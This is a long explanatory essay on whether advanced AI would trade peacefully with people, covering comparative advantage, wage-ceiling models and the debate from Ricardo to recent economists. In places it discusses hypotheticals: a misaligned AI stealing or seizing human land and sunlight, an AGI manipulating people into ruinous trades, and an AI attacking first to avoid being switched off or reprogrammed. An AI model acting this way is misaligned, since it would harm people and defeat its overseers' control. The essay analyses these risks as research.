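# Would advanced AI treat people well because trade pays? The economic argument and the objection from technological unemployment

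## The argument that AI would trade with people, and what it has to show

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do every kind of human work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or human organisation at nearly everything. Some economists, lawyers and writers on AI argue that humanity could live beside such systems in reasonable comfort, even if the systems cared about no one, because they would gain from trading with people. The AI would want things that people own or can make, it would lose less by buying them than by fighting for them, and people would live on the proceeds.

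The main objection is that a trading partner can lose its value. Horses had plenty of work until engines did it more cheaply, and then many horses' work was worth less than their feed. Economists call the human version technological unemployment, in which people lose work because machines do it for less, whether or not other work appears later.

Much of the interest in the argument comes from the fear of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The term covers cases of very different severity. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the fullest recent defence of trade as a safeguard, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein count even a partial mismatch as misalignment, such as an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by forty percent. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson models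 a misaligned superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. If trade protects people even in that case, their survival does not depend wholly on getting an AI's goals right.

Writers also use "AGI" to mean different things. Thompson means a system as capable as humans at any task. Salib and Goldstein include any system that can substitute for human labour across a wide range of the economy, so their AGI may still do some jobs worse than people. That makes it easier for them to find something people could sell.

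### The argument in its simplest form

An AI with almost any goal needs inputs such as energy, metal and computing hardware. Thompson's example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which people own. It can pay the market price in cash, effort or computing power, or it can steal the zinc. It would gain most by stealing without being punished, but in Thompson's starting case people can punish theft severely enough that the AI does better by buying, so it buys even though it doesn't care about the sellers.

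Salib and Goldstein describe a bargain in which people promise AIs some computing power to use for their own ends, and the AIs give people the cure for a deadly cancer. Each side gives up something it values less than what it gets. Over billions of such deals, the gains become enormous, and a war would forfeit the gains from all later deals.

A common retort is that people do not trade with ants. Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks this is because people cannot tell ants what to do or hold them to a promise. Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as clearing pipes or keeping other insects off crops. By her rough figures, a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, which costs around $3 in sugar. For perhaps $5 a day, it could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, where human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. AI can talk to people,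 so the obstacle that prevents trade with ants does not apply.

Simon Lermen's post *Comparative advantage and AI* opposes the whole argument and dismisses trade with ants. In the discussion below it, he adds that even ants with a language could not understand or carry out most human instructions, and that people might be in the same position relative to a superintelligence. Grace had already answered a similar objection, arguing that useful trade needs very few shared concepts, since "go over there and we won't kill you" would already accomplish a lot.

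Grace has the stronger argument in that exchange, because a large gap in ability does not by itself rule out deals. But in her simplest deal, the ants leave the house and in return nobody poisons them. Both sides gain, but the ants gain only their survival. Grace also concedes that a time may come when people can do nothing that AI cannot, whereas ants can do many things that people cannot.

### Four claims that the argument runs together

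"AI will trade with us" can mean that people will have something to sell, that selling it will earn them a living, that a much stronger AI will buy from them rather than take, or that respect for property is enough for a good life. The hopeful conclusion that AI will treat people well usually depends on all four claims, and the kind of evidence differs for each.

Economists are most confident that people will have something to sell. Their reason is comparative advantage, the ability to produce something at a lower opportunity cost than someone else, even someone who is better at everything. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, adds that as AI improves, wages fall relative to the cost of computing until people are again the cheaper choice for some tasks. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their account of peace through commerce assumes that both sides have something valuable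 to offer.

Whether the sale earns a living depends on the price. A subsistence wage is the lowest pay that covers the food, shelter and energy a worker needs to stay alive. Suppose those cost $20 a day, and a machine can do a day of someone's work for $2. An employer will offer that person at most $2 a day. The person has a job offer, and very possibly a comparative advantage, but cannot live on the pay. "Technological unemployment" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the danger, because it does not require anyone to be out of work. Hendrickson raises the same worry, since his mechanism keeps people employed by lowering their relative pay.

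In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the sale of a cookie. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, and the same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if he valued it at more than $77 and had no cheaper place to buy it. People who hope to trade with a superintelligence for their sunlight face the same test. They must offer something that it values more than the sunlight and that its own factories couldn't make with fewer resources.

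The claim that a stronger AI would buy what people own rather than take it is about power, so wage figures can't settle it. One commenter on Lermen's post observed that the theorem of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone, not with killing the other party and keeping its property. Owning valuable property doesn't protect people from this and may even attract theft.

Even if nobody steals anything, property rights may not be enough to secure a good life. They let people refuse a bad deal, but they do not help people recognise one, and they give little to someone who owns nothing.

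So people could have work to offer while the other three claims fail. Their pay could be too low to live on, a stronger party could seize what they have, or a run of lawful bargains could ruin them. People can also live well without selling labour, as retired people often do, because they own things and other people respect their ownership. Proving that work will always exist, or that wages will collapse, therefore settles much less about how well people will live than it seems to.

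### The survey that set out the dispute

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) sets out both sides of the trade argument in about a page, under the heading of legal and economic controls. Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote it with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. When Sotala announced the technical report version in 2013, he called it the first comprehensive survey of its field.

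The economist Robin Hanson wanted a legal order that both humans and AGIs would have an interest in upholding, and thought it mattered more that AGIs respect property than that they share human values. James Miller interprets Hanson as suggesting that humanity might keep a small fraction of the world's wealth and, in effect, retire. J. Storrs Hall wanted dealings with machines to rest on universal rules of property and reciprocity. The roboticist Hans Moravec trusted the market less and expected more efficient robots to squeeze people out of existence unless governments taxed the robots' output to support them.

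Sotala and Yampolskiy then raise three objections. First, technological progress can push wages below the level people need to survive, as the example of Britain's horses shows. Second, the argument from gains from trade assumes that AGIs would lack the will or the opportunity to eliminate humans and replace them with better trading partners, much as people clear forests to build houses. Third, an AGI could harm people without infringing their property rights, by selling them addictive substances or talking them into a series of voluntary trades that left them with almost nothing.

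Each objection applies to a different part of the case. The objection about wages challenges the hope that people could live by working, but it hardly affects Hanson's proposal, since his retired humanity does not live on wages. The possibility of replacement threatens both Hanson's proposal and the argument from trade. Manipulation could ruin even Hanson's retired property owners, and AGIs could practise it while obeying the law to the letter. The survey covers these objections briefly and offers no model or estimate of how likely such outcomes are, so it is more useful for laying out the dispute than for settling it.

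Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that work on making AGIs safe should come before fitting them into human society. Fitting them in would require strong enforcement against dangerous AGIs, and once AGIs had grown powerful, people could not supply that enforcement without help from AGIs that already had the right values. AI power would also have to rise gradually, because a small group of AGIs that took control quickly would never have to bargain. Salib and Goldstein dispute this order, arguing that legal rights for AIs can make peace the better strategy even for AIs whose goals people do not share.

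### AIs that people own and AIs that act for themselves

Some of the disagreement since then comes from authors imagining different scenarios. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already distinguished between harm that AGIs might do through the groups controlling them and harm they might do against their owners' wishes.

If people own the AIs, an AI is capital, like a factory, and its earnings go to its owner. The main threat to everyone else is poverty, though governments can still tax the owners. Owners could also turn to violence, for example by using AGIs to plan a coup, but people would be giving the orders.

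An independent AI pursues its own goals and controls its own resources. People can still become poor if AIs are independent, and they also face a trading partner that might kill or rob them. Courts can restrain it only if someone is strong enough to enforce their judgments. Today's AIs are company property, which Salib and Goldstein consider dangerous because a company will want to switch off or reprogram a misaligned AGI, giving the AGI a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them, which would legally turn owned AIs into independent traders.

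Most of the argument about wages assumes that AIs have owners. Hendrickson and Maxwell Tabarrok are among the optimists. Tabarrok argues in *AGI will not make labor worthless* that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and will own the AIs. On the other side, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes human comparative advantage as limited to a shrinking set of domains. The economist Anton Korinek, according to a summary of his talk in *The economics of transformative AI*, holds that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* warns that, in strictly economic terms, keeping people alive may not be worth the resources. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives wages that settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker, an amount that may not cover food.

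In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) guesses that there is roughly a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He stresses that he is forecasting wages, not welfare, because people could live on dividends, state support or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and expect full automation to make most people much better off even as their wages collapse.

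Thompson, Grace, Yudkowsky and Lermen mostly have independent AIs in mind. Thompson, the most systematic of the hopeful writers, concludes that the very worst outcome can happen only if people can neither punish the AI nor flee to a rival AI, and the AI gives little weight to the future. Yudkowsky and Lermen answer that a superintelligence could often do better by taking the land, energy or sunlight that people use than by trading with them.

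An argument that works for owned AIs can fail for independent ones. Tabarrok's argument, for example, depends on people owning the AIs and spending the gains. But the distinction between owned and independent AIs may not last. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected AGIs that start as obedient tools to take over more and more decisions, until replacing them became very hard. The pseudonymous cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, imagines AI companies that trade with one another and compete for territory, a few with a handful of people in charge and others with none. He expects competition to make both kinds behave alike. If he is right, a human owner who wanted to spend heavily on other people's welfare would lose ground to rivals who did not.

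## Comparative advantage: what it proves and what it assumes

The opportunity cost of something is the next best use of the time or resources it takes. A surgeon who takes a day off to paint her fence pays for the paint, but the operations she gives up are a larger cost. A party has a comparative advantage in producing something if its opportunity cost is lower than the other party's, whereas absolute advantage only means being able to produce it with fewer resources. One party can have the absolute advantage in everything, but nobody can have the comparative advantage in everything, because a relatively low opportunity cost for one good implies a relatively high one for another.

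The classic demonstration is in *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of a book the economist David Ricardo first published in 1817. Ricardo supposed that a unit of cloth takes 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, while a unit of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs less labour for both. But to make a unit of wine, England gives up 1.2 units of cloth and Portugal only about 0.9, so Portugal has the comparative advantage in wine and England in cloth. If they trade one unit of cloth for one unit of wine, England gets its wine for the labour of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth for the labour of 80 instead of 90. Together they produce two units of each good with 360 man-years of labour instead of 390.

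### One AI and one cook

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 designs or 100 meals, and a person can make 1 design or 2 meals. The AI is a thousand times better at designing and fifty times better at cooking. Yet it gives up ten designs for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a design. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in cooking, and at any exchange rate between 0.5 and 10 designs per meal, both do better by trading than by making everything themselves.

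In this example, each of them works ten hours a day. At first the AI designs for nine hours and cooks for one, and the person spends five hours on each task. Then the person switches to cooking all day, and the AI cooks just enough to keep the total number of meals the same.

| | AI | Person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before specialising | 9,000 designs, 100 meals | 5 designs, 10 meals | 9,005 designs, 110 meals |
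| After specialising | 9,100 designs, 90 meals | 0 designs, 20 meals | 9,100 designs, 110 meals |

There are now 95 more designs and the same number of meals, though nobody worked longer or got better at anything. The person gave up 5 designs to cook 10 extra meals, which saved the AI six minutes of cooking, enough time to make 100 designs. If the person sells the AI 10 meals for 3 designs each, the person ends the day with 10 meals and 30 designs, a gain of 25 designs. The AI ends with 100 meals and 9,070 designs, a gain of 70 designs.

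This result is arithmetic, so it holds however capable AI becomes, except when the two opportunity costs are equal. If the AI could cook 2,000 meals an hour, it would give up half a design for each meal, just as the person does, and neither would gain by trading. If the AI became even better at cooking, the person's comparative advantage would switch to designing.

Some writers use "comparative advantage" more loosely, to mean whatever people still do better than machines. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls human comparative advantage provisional because AI may close the gap in physical intuition. Closing that gap would end an absolute advantage, but people could still have a comparative advantage, as the cook in the example does despite being worse at both jobs.

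### A gain is not an income

The person cooks two meals an hour, so an hour of the person's work earns between 1 and 20 designs. An hour of the AI's work is worth 1,000 designs, so the person's hour trades for between 3.6 and 72 seconds of the AI's work.

Competition determines where in that range the price settles. In the table, the AI still cooks most of the meals itself, so if many such AIs competed for the cooks' meals, each would bid up to 10 designs per meal, and the cooks would get nearly all the gain from trade. If there were more cooks than the AIs could use, some would have to go back to designing, and the price would fall towards half a design, where trade adds nothing to a cook's income.

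As AI improves, the most the person can earn by cooking depends on how the AI's abilities at the two jobs compare, and hardly at all on how capable it is overall. If the AI becomes ten times better at both jobs, it still gives up ten designs to cook a meal, so the person's hour still earns at most 20 designs, even though the AI's hour is now worth 10,000. If it becomes ten times better only at designing, the person could earn up to 200. If it becomes ten times better only at cooking, the most the person could earn drops to 2.

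The theorem guarantees a gain over the outside option, which is what a party gets without a deal, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum income. The cook looks safe only because the example assumes a free kitchen and ingredients, so the cook can always eat. Ricardo's countries had their own vineyards and pastures to fall back on. A worker with no land or savings has a very poor outside option, and a small gain over it may not buy enough food.

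Charles Dillon notes in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that comparative advantage holds in Africa as much as anywhere, yet by his figures about 20 percent of Africans are undernourished and 78 percent cannot afford a healthy diet. A critic in the comments argues that the theorem does not apply to superintelligence at all. Dillon replies that in theory it nearly always applies, but that this is no comfort, because wages can go to zero anyway.

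The formal model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar picture. Firms bid for workers of different kinds, and every firm bids less for one kind than those workers could get elsewhere, so no firm hires them. But people who are good at coordinating others can earn more in the model than an AI that is far more competent than they are in every field, because they make a whole team of AIs more productive. In one simulation, where skilled producers outnumber coordinators ten to one, the producers leave employment as AI improves and the coordinators keep their jobs, though wages fall for both groups.

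### Smith's argument from scarce computing power

The best-known attempt to argue from the theorem to good pay is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task, but still thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024.

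Smith starts with a venture capitalist called Marc who types faster than any secretary. Marc hires a secretary anyway, because there is only one of him and an hour spent typing is an hour away from his deals. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, a limit on what one party can produce that does not apply to the other. He argues that for AI the constraint is computing power, or compute. The world's supply of it is limited at any moment, and human brains and muscles use none.

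In Smith's main example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value by using a unit of compute for a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. The same compute would produce $2,000 if the AI did electrical engineering instead, so using it on the patient gives up $1,000. The economy therefore does best when the AI does engineering and the human sees patients, even though the AI produces five times as much value as a doctor. Smith expects human work to pay well because of growth. If AI made the economy grow by 10 or 20 percent a year, he thinks people would soon be rich enough to pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment without hesitation.

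*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) gives a formula for an employer's choice that fits this reasoning. For a task that takes a person one hour at wage *w*, the firm can instead pay for compute plus *v* hours of human checking. It uses AI when the compute costs no more than (1 − *v*)*w*. At a wage of $30 an hour and with twelve minutes of checking, the firm uses AI if the compute costs $24 or less. More expensive compute leaves more tasks to people, as Smith says. A lower wage does too, which is the route to employment that worries Hendrickson. At $3 an hour and with the same checking, the firm uses AI only if the compute costs $2.40 or less.

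If compute stays scarce, people would probably keep physical work longest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy, can take far more computation than mathematics or logic. In its model, people can keep doing physical tasks that need enough compute indefinitely, as long as the total supply of compute is bounded. Labour then keeps a positive share of national income, though that share can be small.

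Critics usually reply that Smith underestimates how cheap compute will get. In an update to the essay, Smith answers that his argument holds however abundant compute becomes. He reasons that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI, so the opportunity cost of compute keeps rising.

Compute will always have some opportunity cost, but demand raises that cost while new supply lowers it, and the theorem doesn't determine which effect is stronger. Suppose that anyone can build and run another unit of compute for $50 an hour. Builders would keep adding units long after the $2,000 engineering jobs had run out, until an AI appointment cost not much more than $50. A patient would then pay about $50 for care worth $1,000. A human doctor whose care is worth $200 could not compete even by working for free.

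Smith's case therefore depends on compute being hard to expand. An essay that Econlib published in May 2026 argues that it will be, because chips are approaching physical limits. The essay estimates that transistor density can improve about 140-fold before gates are as narrow as a carbon atom, the smallest possible width. But the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024 alone, and people can build more chips even if transistors stop shrinking. The essay also cites energy, land and growing demand as reasons for scarcity, and concedes that if compute becomes cheap enough, the floor under wages drops too.

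Smith has qualified the word "high-paying". In a second update to his essay, he cites a formal model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). As he reads it, wages drop suddenly when machines take over the last task that only people could do. Comparative advantage still gives people work, so wages stay above zero, but people no longer earn a premium for their skill. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that many readers had mistaken a conditional claim for a promise. He now presents the essay as a case for laws that stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy people need.

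### Quality and speed

The technology writer Steve Newman answered Smith within days, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. One of his objections is that in much work, longer hours can't make up for lower quality. In the designs-and-meals example, both cooks' meals are equally good, so the slower cook can make up the difference by working longer. But Newman would not want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and he doubts that anyone would let people drive delivery vans once AIs were much safer drivers. Most jobs also use up materials, and an AI may turn the same materials into a better product.

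One of Newman's readers defended Smith by arguing that the AIs would be busy with fusion research and curing disease, so an AI surgeon would be very expensive and patients would settle for a human one. This argument is consistent, but it requires compute to stay very expensive relative to what patients can pay. People who can pay a human doctor $2,000 for an appointment can also bid for a much better AI doctor, so the human doctor keeps them as patients only if the price of compute rises at least as fast as their ability to pay.

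Newman also doubts that people could retrain as fast as their comparative advantage shifted. Smith shares this worry and imagines doctoring passing from people to AI and back a decade later, by which time the medical schools would have withered. Ricardo had already described the mechanism. If England discovers a better way of making wine, Portugal loses its wine exports, although "no change whatever takes place in the circumstances of Portugal". A worker can likewise lose an occupation because of an improvement somewhere else. The theorem compares one settled division of labour with another and leaves out the years of lost income in between.

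### What the theorem assumes

Ricardo's result holds only if each side has a fixed stock of workers, dealing with the other side costs little, each side owns itself, and a side that doesn't trade is left alone.

**A fixed stock of workers.** Ricardo acknowledged that his argument assumes each country keeps its own capital and workers. He wrote that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would be even better off if England's capital and labour moved to Portugal and made both goods there. On his figures, two units of each would then take 340 man-years, against 360 with trade. He thought this didn't happen because people were reluctant to send their capital abroad or live under foreign laws. He saw no such barrier within a country, where capital would quickly move from London to Yorkshire if it earned more there.

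Nothing comparable ties capital to human workers. An investor who can earn more from a data centre than from a business that employs people can move the money as freely as between Yorkshire and London. Ricardo does give one example that works within a country, in a footnote about two men who both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by a fifth at hats and a third at shoes, so he should make only shoes and leave the hats to the other. The example works because nobody can copy the better shoemaker. An AI's owner can run as many copies as there are chips for, which limits what people can charge for the same work.

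Newman pressed this point in an email exchange he published as *Conversation with Noah Smith* (2024). He asked why a ruler who cared only about material wealth would spend anything on keeping people alive, when the same resources could go into chip factories, solar panels and mining robots. Smith replied that comparative advantage needs some limit on AI that does not apply to people. He suggested Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman pointed out that the world could still build more factories, even older kinds if necessary, and Smith agreed.

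They ended up with similar views. If nature or a legal cap on data centres' energy use limits how much AI the economy can build, people should have plenty of work. If there is no limit and AI can replace all human skills, people will need another way to get a share of the wealth, such as public ownership of natural resources. Newman said he did not expect any serious natural limit. Trade theory cannot settle whether there will be one, because that depends on chip-making and energy supply.

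Ricardo also assumes that workers exist whether or not anyone trades with them, so using their labour takes nothing away from Portugal. Once the land that feeds people could instead hold solar panels to power more AIs, the cost of employing people includes their upkeep.

**Low transaction costs.** Newman's third objection to Smith was that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it takes to explain the job to a person. In the example, even at the lowest possible price, an hour of the person's cooking saves the AI only the time it needs to make 19 designs, about 68 seconds. If giving instructions and checking the food takes longer than that, the AI does better to cook for itself. For an AI a hundred times faster at both jobs, the saving is about 0.7 seconds. The theorem still holds when the gap in ability widens, but transaction costs become far more likely to cancel the gain unless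 they shrink too.

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show how checking costs can shift work from people to AI even where people are cheaper. In their model, a job is a sequence of steps. A human must check a single step done by AI, but if AI does several steps in a row, the human checks only the last. If the result is wrong, AI repeats the whole run.

One of their examples has three steps. A person can do the first in 25 units of time, while handing it to AI would take about 26 units of checking, including repeats. The second takes a person 6 units and would take AI about 12, because AI succeeds only 30 percent of the time. The third takes a person 8 and AI about 4. Giving each step to whoever needs less time for it takes 35.4 units in total. Letting AI run all three and checking once at the end takes 15.6. AI therefore does the second step, even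 though it is worse at it, because bringing in a person would interrupt the run.

The pattern already appears in data on how people use AI. Demirer and colleagues find that the steps AI performs come in unbroken blocks far more often than they would by chance, and that AI is more likely to do a given step when it also does the neighbouring ones. Their model assumes that each use of AI costs the firm nothing, so it leaves out the scarcity Smith relies on. If compute cost more than the 19.8 units of saved time were worth, people would get their two steps back.

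**Owning oneself and being left alone.** The pseudonymous writer Sherrinford examines both conditions in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*. The theorem compares trading with being left alone, and that comparison is meaningful only if a country can refuse the deal and keep what it makes. Sherrinford imagines an evil twin of Ricardo, in whose version of the example England conquers Portugal. England's dictator would still want each country to make what it is relatively good at, because that yields the most wine and cloth. But the Portuguese now face death if they don't cooperate, and whether they benefit depends entirely on what the dictator wants.

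The same thing can happen to the cook. An AI that owned the cook would set the working day shown in the table, with the same output of 9,100 designs and 110 meals, because comparative advantage still determines the best use of everyone's time. But it would not have to pay the cook. If the cook needs three meals a day to stay alive, the AI could take the other seventeen of the cook's twenty, leaving the cook worse off than before trade, with three meals instead of ten meals and five designs.

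Sherrinford concludes that horses are not a counterexample to Ricardo's theorem, which does not apply to them because they never chose to trade with their owners and could not leave. In the case of the European settlement of the Americas, the theorem implies that Europeans could have grown richer by trading and leaving people their land, but it does not rule out that they could grow richer still by taking it. A superintelligence able to seize what people own would face the same choice, as in Thompson's zinc example. Sherrinford reread the post for a review of writing from 2024, still endorsed it, and found the idea of people trading with a superintelligence "rather strange".

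Smith's essay leaves this problem aside. He explicitly assumes that people own the AIs and receive the profits, and he lists the possibility that AI will come to own itself among his worries. But even without conquest, people who have full legal ownership of their labour can lack the alternative that Ricardo's countries had. Portugal could turn down England's cloth because it could make its own, whereas someone without land, tools or savings who turns down every wage on offer has no means of making a living.

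## How human wages could fall below the cost of living

Once AI can do the same work as a person, the price of hiring an AI limits how high that person's wage can go.

### The most an employer would pay

Suppose an employer can hire an AI for *c* dollars an hour. In the designs-and-meals example, the person cooks 2 meals an hour and the AI cooks 100, so no employer will pay the person more than 0.02*c* an hour to cook. The AI designs a thousand times faster than the person, so designing would pay the person at most 0.001*c* an hour.

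The person can earn the most by cooking, where the wage is at most 0.02*c*. In general, the ceiling is *c* times the person's output relative to the AI's, in the task where that ratio is highest. If an AI costs $1 an hour, the person can earn at most 2 cents an hour. Suppose the person needs $3 a day to stay alive and works ten hours a day. They then need 30 cents an hour, which cooking can pay only if the AI costs at least $15 an hour.

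Restrepo reaches the same ceiling by valuing workers according to the compute an AI would need to do their work. In his model, a person's wage cannot exceed the value of that compute in the task where replacing them takes the most compute. Some jobs may stay entirely human, but they pay less than this ceiling. So many people are available for them that wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

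The wage ceiling applies only to people whose work AI can fully take over. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect those workers to earn what it costs to automate their tasks. Pay will probably rise a lot for workers who do essential tasks that machines still cannot do.

An AI's owner can run another copy of it, so competition among owners tends to push *c* down towards the cost of hardware and electricity. Smith in effect expects that cost to stay high. Human experts can't be copied, and they can earn far more than the least they would accept because they are scarce. In an example from *Organizing Intelligence*, six programmers would each work for 0.25 but earn 1.49, because buyers want much more than six people can produce.

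*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) treats AI as a perfect substitute for labour, which means that AI can replace workers in every use at a fixed rate. In its model, if the amount of other equipment stays the same, adding AI lowers both the human wage and the rent that AI earns, unless people would stop working rather than take any pay cut.

Comparing one person with one AI can underrate people who work in teams. *Organizing Intelligence* describes a programmer who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer with the reverse scores. A firm needs both skills, so a firm with only one kind of specialist has a competence of 1.8, while a firm with an even mix has a competence of 5. When writers join the programmers, a programmer's pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13, though nobody has become better at coding. By the same formula, an AI that scored 4 at both skills would be more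 competent than any lone specialist but less competent than the mixed team, while an AI that scored 9 at both would be more competent than the team too.

The ceiling on wages also does not apply where buyers insist on a human. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) lists eight reasons demand for human workers may outlast AGI. He considers four of them temporary: machines take time to spread, some know-how exists only in people's heads, customers distrust machines, and the law reserves certain jobs for people. The other four should last longer. Parents may want a human to look after their children, sports fans want to watch people, many religions require a human to perform their rites, and someone has to judge whether AI is behaving as people want.

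In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Restrepo is more sceptical. He imagines an AI as skilled as the world's best therapists and available at any hour, and asks whether patients would still insist on a human.

A preference for humans removes the ceiling on wages only for buyers who would refuse an AI at any price. If customers will pay three times as much for a human waiter as for an equally good robot, the ceiling on the waiter's wage is three times as high, but it still falls when robots get cheaper. Wages also depend on how many jobs there are where customers prefer humans, because displaced workers from every other occupation would compete for them.

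### What a low wage can buy

A person earning two cents an hour could still buy food, because cheap AI also makes goods cheap. When the AI costs $1 an hour, it can supply a meal for 1 cent, so an hour of the person's work buys two meals. If that hourly cost, *c*, falls to 10 cents, the wage ceiling drops to 0.2 cents and the price of a meal to 0.1 cents, so an hour's work still buys two meals. However low *c* goes, the person can buy as many meals as they could have cooked in the same time.

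The person starves only if the cost of living does not fall along with *c*. It may not, because real cooks must pay for a kitchen and ingredients, and a growing AI economy would compete with them for land and energy. Korinek warns that computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food.

For wages to fall below the cost of living, AI has to make workers plentiful while something that people need to live stays scarce. Many people reason that nobody will pay them a decent wage once a machine can do their job for the price of a little electricity. This argument is incomplete, because if that electricity can do a whole day's human work, it is worth a lot and may stay expensive.

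### Land that nobody can make more of

In economics, a fixed factor is an input whose supply cannot be expanded. Barnett's argument, written for Epoch AI, combines a fixed factor with AI that can replace people in every job, including any that appear later.

Barnett's historical model is the world before the Industrial Revolution, when farmland was scarce and technology improved slowly. As the population grew, each extra worker had less land to work with and added less to the harvest, so wages sank to subsistence. Barnett argues that putting AGIs to work on a large scale would have the same effect as a huge increase in the number of workers.

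A simplified version of his equation, with illustrative exponents, shows how large the effect could be:

Output = *A*(*L* + *M*)^0.6 × *T*^0.4

*L* is the number of human workers, *M* is the number of AI workers (each able to replace one person), *T* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the exponents are also shares of income, so workers of both kinds together earn 60 percent and landowners 40 percent. The wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

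Wage = 0.6*A*(*L* + *M*)^−0.4 × *T*^0.4

If AI makes the number of workers a hundred times larger while land and technology stay the same, the wage falls by about 84 percent, since 100^−0.4 is about 0.16. Output and the rent on land both grow almost sixteenfold. Someone who used to earn $100 a day would earn about $16, which is less than the $20 a day assumed in an earlier example as the cost of survival. *A* would have to rise about 6.3-fold to keep the wage unchanged.

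A land share of 40 percent is high for a modern economy. Korinek and Suh use 10 percent for the fixed factor in their simulation, and with that figure the same hundredfold increase lowers wages much less.

| Growth in total labour | Fall in wages if land earns 40% | Fall in wages if land earns 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 84% | 37% |
| 10,000-fold | 97% | 60% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 99.6% | 75% |

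The table measures wages in goods generally, but wages fall much further when measured in land. In this model, a hundredfold increase in labour means that a day's wage rents only a hundredth as much land as before. This is true for either land share and however much technology improves, because a higher *A* raises wages and rents in the same proportion. A worker could then afford a television but not the land needed to grow their food, unless someone had also found a way to grow it on far less land.

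In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died, labour became scarcer, and wages recovered. AGI removes that floor because AIs can keep working when wages are too low for people to survive. Wages can then fall to the cost of running an AI, which Barnett expects to be lower than the cost of feeding a person. Even on hardware no more efficient than a brain, an AI that never tires or loses concentration would get more done than a person using the same energy.

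Barnett does not expect this to happen quickly. In the short run, he worries more about a shortage of equipment than of land. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. If AI workers multiply much faster than the railways and factories they work with, each extra worker adds little output. But AIs could also help to build railways and factories and invent new technologies, and for many years those inventions might raise wages faster than the growing number of workers lowers them.

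Barnett thinks crowding must eventually lower wages more than inventions raise them, because technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In a civilisation that had reached the limits of physics, the wage would still be only what one more worker added to production. Critics find it absurd to worry about wages there, since such a civilisation could easily meet everyone's needs. The existence of ultimate limits doesn't show when wages would fall, however, so Barnett's estimate of a one in three chance within 20 years depends on whether crowding lowers wages faster than inventions raise them in that time, which is much less certain.

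### Why some models have wages rising

Wages could instead rise if people can make more of every input except human labour. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) argue that new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers. They find that it will raise the average wage as long as investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have in most data.

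Suppose an economy with one kind of worker makes 100 units of a single product. The owners of its machines must receive 40 units to make their investment worthwhile, and workers get the remaining 60. An invention then lets the same people and machines produce 120. If machine owners ask for more than 40, someone else will build machines and accept the usual return, so the extra 20 goes to the workers. Any additional machines earn just enough to cover their own cost, so they don't reduce workers' pay either.

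In the longer 2017 version, Caselli and Manning's result requires that doubling every input doubles output, that markets are competitive, and that the interest rate stays the same. All workers gain if they can also move freely between occupations; otherwise, some may lose even as the average wage rises. The argument fails if another input becomes scarce, as in Barnett's case. Caselli and Manning's own example is a rare earth that robots need, whose owners could then collect the gains.

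Caselli and Manning also consider robots identical to people, the case that matters most for AGI. In their model, wages and all prices then fall to zero, so the model cannot determine how much a wage will buy. They say that answering this would require a model of the transition. Their result is therefore good evidence about technologies that still need people, but much weaker evidence about machines that do not need them.

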